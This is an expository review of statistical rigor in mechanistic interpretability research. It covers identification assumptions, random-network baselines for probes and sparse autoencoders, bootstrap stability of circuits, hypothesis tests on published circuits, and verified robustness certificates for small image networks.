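*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases, borrowed from economics. A paper should state whether its claim is causal, explain what justifies the causal conclusion, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe what would change if an assumption failed. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the patch doesn't switch on a dormant pathway and that the chosen metric reflects the property of interest. The paper's slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a high faithfulness score shows that an explanation fits, but concluding that no rival fits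 equally well requires further assumptions.

In an audit of ten well-known papers, none had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed some of them and four stated none. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the two, three did so in part, and two clearly separated them, both of which were studies of how such tests fail.

Lin and Liu's sample is small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it, so the figures can't show how common the practice is. A second audit, of 30 papers, had two coders, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so the full papers may still contain the sections on assumptions that the audit didn't find. The coders agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how far each disclosed its assumptions. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, since a reader can check any one paper for the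 assumptions it needs.

Listing an explanation's assumptions can show which experiment to run next. For example, someone who infers from a perfect IIA that a language model tracks the order of two names assumes that the alignment map doesn't supply this ability itself. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained model tests this assumption, which fails when the map is non-linear and the names are familiar.

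## Chance results, sampling error and formal guarantees

Fitting an alignment map to an untrained model is a null comparison, in which researchers run a method where there should be nothing to find and look at the results. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, borrow the idea from neuroscience. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. If 10,000 tests each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about ten will give one from noise alone.

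### Probes on random networks

Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from a version of BERT with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe on its activations predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative.

The comparison with the salmon slightly understates what the probe finds. The salmon had no information about the photographs, but a random network still computes its activations from the words in the review. "Awful" and "wonderful" therefore produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The sentiment is decodable, but it would be false to claim that BERT learned to represent it.

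To test that claim, Méloux and colleagues repeat the analysis on $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. If $T$ is the trained network's score and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the random networks' scores, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the 20 random networks used for comparison. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. A third test, on the locations of places, compared Pythia-160M with versions that kept its trained word embeddings but had their other layers randomised. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than those versions.

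With only twenty random networks, the negative result on sentiment is weak evidence. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant at the 5% level only if it outperforms all twenty. If even one random network does as well as the layer, the p-value rises to 0.095. The salmon analysis lacked a correction for multiple comparisons, and making that correction across BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks.

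Méloux and colleagues regard this test as a low bar anyway. Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher states which questions about the network the explanation should answer and how much weight each has ($\mu$), which explanations are allowed, and how to measure an error ($D$). The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest expected error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\bigr],$$

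where $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that $e$ predicts. Anything researchers find from a limited number of runs is an estimate of this best explanation and should come with a statement of uncertainty. For surface cues, the choice of $\mu$ matters most, because it has to give weight to inputs on which cue and content disagree.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

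In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a null comparison between SAEs from trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and SAEs from several randomised versions of each model. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third was the model before its first training step. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens in a text.

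In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The test could still give a bad score, since the result was close to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise instead of each token's embedding. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively poorly.

A random transformer responds to the same token in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find features that fire on a single word. A description such as "fires on the word 'river'" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in randomised models it was usually smaller and did not increase in this way. The descriptions may well be correct in both cases, but their scores don't show whether a feature represents a word or something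 more abstract.

The sparse structure could come from the text itself. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse. A random matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse code with new directions, so an SAE can still recover that code. But transformers aren't linear, and in toy experiments random MLPs also made inputs look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the sparsity already in the text or the sparsity added by the network matters more.

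A random network therefore controls for what a method can extract from the text and the architecture without any learning by the network. This covers many surface cues, such as length and layout, which leave traces even in random activations, but not cues that the network learned to use. If training made a model more sensitive to multiple-choice layout, a probe that follows layout would score higher on that model than on any random network. To detect this, researchers need to test the trained network on inputs that have the layout without the content. A feature can also be important even if a method finds it no better in the trained network than in random ones, because the trained network may use information, such as a word's identity, that a random network only passes along.

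Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. In their headline result, these SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But these SAEs weren't very random, because each feature direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with it.

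Completely frozen random directions are a cleaner baseline for chance, and they showed a wider gap. They scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained directions. In another type of SAE, they explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. But when Korznikov and colleagues predicted a concept from the single best feature, frozen and trained directions both reached an accuracy of 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck.

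The opposite check used synthetic data with known features. One common type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features, while another type recovered 99.9% of them.

### How much a circuit changes with the sample

The result of a circuit search also depends on chance, because a different sample of prompts may give a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures this variation with the bootstrap, repeating the whole search 100 times on prompts drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the original set. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a date range with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

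On average, two circuits from the same model and task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Circuits of equal size with this overlap share 72% of their edges. With new datasets from a similar source, the overlap was 0.79, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.80.

I wouldn't conclude from this that circuits are more stable under rewording than under resampling. The paraphrase figure leaves out subject-verb agreement, so it averages over a different set of tasks. The figure for new datasets is also puzzling, because a simple average should vary about as much across bootstrap samples as across fresh samples of the same size. Either the bootstrap made these searches look less stable than they are, or the datasets differed in some other way.

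Part of the instability comes from the cut-off between the edges a search keeps and those it drops. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half its mean, and for the fast gradient estimates that most searches use, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the search can keep only one. If their errors are independent, the weaker edge scores higher in about 36% of samples, so the circuit can change from sample to sample even though the network's behavior does not.

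Changing the settings can have a larger effect. For the date task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only 3 edges of a possible 10, yet each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. The indirect-object circuits in the same comparison, which had 3 to 12 edges, are less informative because they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, too often to be acceptable explanations.

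The paper recommends at least 100 bootstrap runs and tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. It helps to report two intervals. The first shows how precisely we know the score of one fixed circuit. To get it, we resample only the test prompts and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting scores. The second shows how much the search varies. For this one, we resample the search prompts, find a new circuit each time and score it on held-out prompts. A list of how often each edge appears is more useful than an average overlap, since it can show that some edges appear consistently while others come and go. The 4,950 pairwise overlaps among 100 circuits are not independent measurements.

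### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. A circuit passes the equivalence test if it outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. It passes the independence test if, after its removal, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's score. To test minimality, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the path's edges, then check whether removing each original edge changes the score more than removing the random one did.

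| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes because a circuit passes each of the three tests unless the data give strong evidence against it. Passing is therefore easier with fewer data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a bad circuit. The failures on minimality were substantial, since the researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

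They also used a more lenient test, which compares a circuit with random ones. Suppose a network has ten edges, and a circuit's faithfulness is the sum of its edges' contributions. Edge $a$ contributes 0.5, $b$ contributes 0.3, $c$ and $d$ contribute 0.1 each, and the other six contribute nothing. A search returns $a$, $b$ and one of the edges that contribute nothing, so the circuit scores 0.8. There are 120 possible circuits with three edges.

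| Circuits with three edges | Number | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and either $c$ or $d$ | 2 | 0.9 |
| $a$, $b$ and a useless edge | 6 | 0.8 |
| All others | 112 | 0.7 or less |

Eight of the 120 circuits have a faithfulness of at least 0.8, so picking three edges at random would do as well as the search one time in fifteen. This makes a score of 0.8 less impressive than it first appears.

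A language model has too many circuits to list, so Shi and colleagues drew 100 at random to test whether a proposed circuit outperforms more than 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the 5% level, it must outperform at least 96 of the 100, because a circuit that outperforms exactly 90% of all circuits would outperform 95 or more of the sample 5.8% of the time, but 96 or more only 2.4% of the time. Our three-edge circuit outperforms 93% of all such circuits, yet it would pass only about one test in five. Drawing more random circuits would raise that chance.

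In a large network, random circuits of the same size are a very weak baseline. If a task needs four particular edges out of 1,000, a random circuit with 50 edges contains all four about six times in a million. Shi and colleagues therefore also used larger random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's size. A random circuit that lacks a tenth of the model will usually lack something the task needs, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. If the task needs 50 edges and each is included independently with 90% probability, the random circuit contains all of them only 0.5% of the time.

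Removing each of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. These tests don't show whether a circuit relies on surface cues, because the proposed circuit and the random ones all run on the same prompts. A circuit that follows a cue will pass just as easily as one that doesn't.

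### Proofs that cover a region

Sampling can't tell us what happens between the inputs that researchers tried. For small networks, Hadad and colleagues close this gap with proofs. Let $f_G(z)$ be the network's output on input $z$, and let $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ be the circuit's output when everything outside it has the fixed activations $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust if

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta$$

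for every $z$ in a region $Z$, usually all the inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some chosen examples. It is patching-robust if, on the chosen examples themselves, the same bound holds for every $\alpha$ that the rest of the network can produce on inputs in such a region. Input robustness varies the input and keeps the ablation fixed, and patching robustness does the reverse.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a bound on how far a circuit's output can differ from the network's over a region of inputs, or to find a counterexample. Suppose a network computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, and the circuit keeps only the first term. For inputs within 0.1 of $x = 0.3$, both outputs range from 0.2 to 0.4. These ranges alone allow a difference of up to 0.2, so they can't prove a bound of 0.1. But both receive the same $x$, so their difference is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, which is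 0 throughout the region. If we widen the region to 0.4 on each side, it includes $x = 0.7$, where the difference is 0.2 and the bound of 0.1 fails.

This is why Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the two halves receive separate inputs, and the full network supplies the activations for the parts the circuit leaves out. The search tests each component in turn and removes it only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within $\delta$. The general problem is NP-hard, so they limit the main computation for each query to 45 seconds, after which the answer could be "unknown".

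They tested this on four image networks, finding a separate circuit for each batch of three images. The table compares the input-robust circuits with those the same search found when it checked only the three images.

| Images | Components in the network | Circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s / 10 min |
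| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

All the certified circuits were robust because the search rejects any that aren't. The more informative result is that the sampled circuits often failed after tiny changes to the images. The results for patching were similar, with between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages being patching-robust. Each certified circuit took up to 90 minutes to find.

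The failure rate depends on how agreement is defined. For the digits, the main criterion required the circuit's logit for the correct class to stay within 2 of the network's. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. The main criterion doesn't guarantee that the circuit and network predict the same class, since it bounds only one logit.

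Circuits certified over larger regions need more neurons. For the digits, raising the radius from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit from 14.5 neurons to 28.8 out of 34, which is not much simpler than the full network. No sampled circuit was robust at the larger radius.

Certification can also help with minimality. In the XOR network with six components, adding a component could break a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region could also come from a single input there. The last condition is demanding, because even two units that vary but are always equal on real inputs violate it.

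### What lies outside the region

The certified regions are very small. For traffic signs the radius was 0.001, which is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A proof over such a region rules out failures from numerical noise, but changes to a surface cue are usually larger than the region covers.

Suppose the content and cue bits can take any value between 0 and 1, and a network outputs 1 if either is above 0.5, using a separate route for each. A circuit keeps only the cue route. A verifier can prove that the network and the circuit agree everywhere within 0.4 of (0,0), where both output 0, and within 0.4 of (1,1), where both output 1. This proof is correct, but it doesn't cover the case where the content is 1 and the cue is 0. The network outputs 1 in that case, while the circuit outputs 0 because it doesn't use the content.

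Hadad and colleagues tested only image networks, but their definition has the same limit for text. A language model turns each token into a vector, and a verifier could cover a small region around those vectors. That region may not contain the vector of any other word. A paraphrase with an extra token has a different number of coordinates, and a new template, which can change the circuit a model uses, is even further away. Because the definition allows several regions, researchers could put one around an example of each known template, but the proof would not cover new templates. It also would not show what the circuit's parts compute, since it compares only outputs.

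Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee over a much wider range. If a circuit and a network agree on all 300 prompts drawn at random from a stated collection, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than 1% of it, because $0.99^{300}$ is just under 0.05. This method works for a model of any size. It is usually the better use of effort when testing for surface cues, as long as the collection contains plenty of prompts in which the cue and the content disagree and the researchers report the score on those prompts separately.
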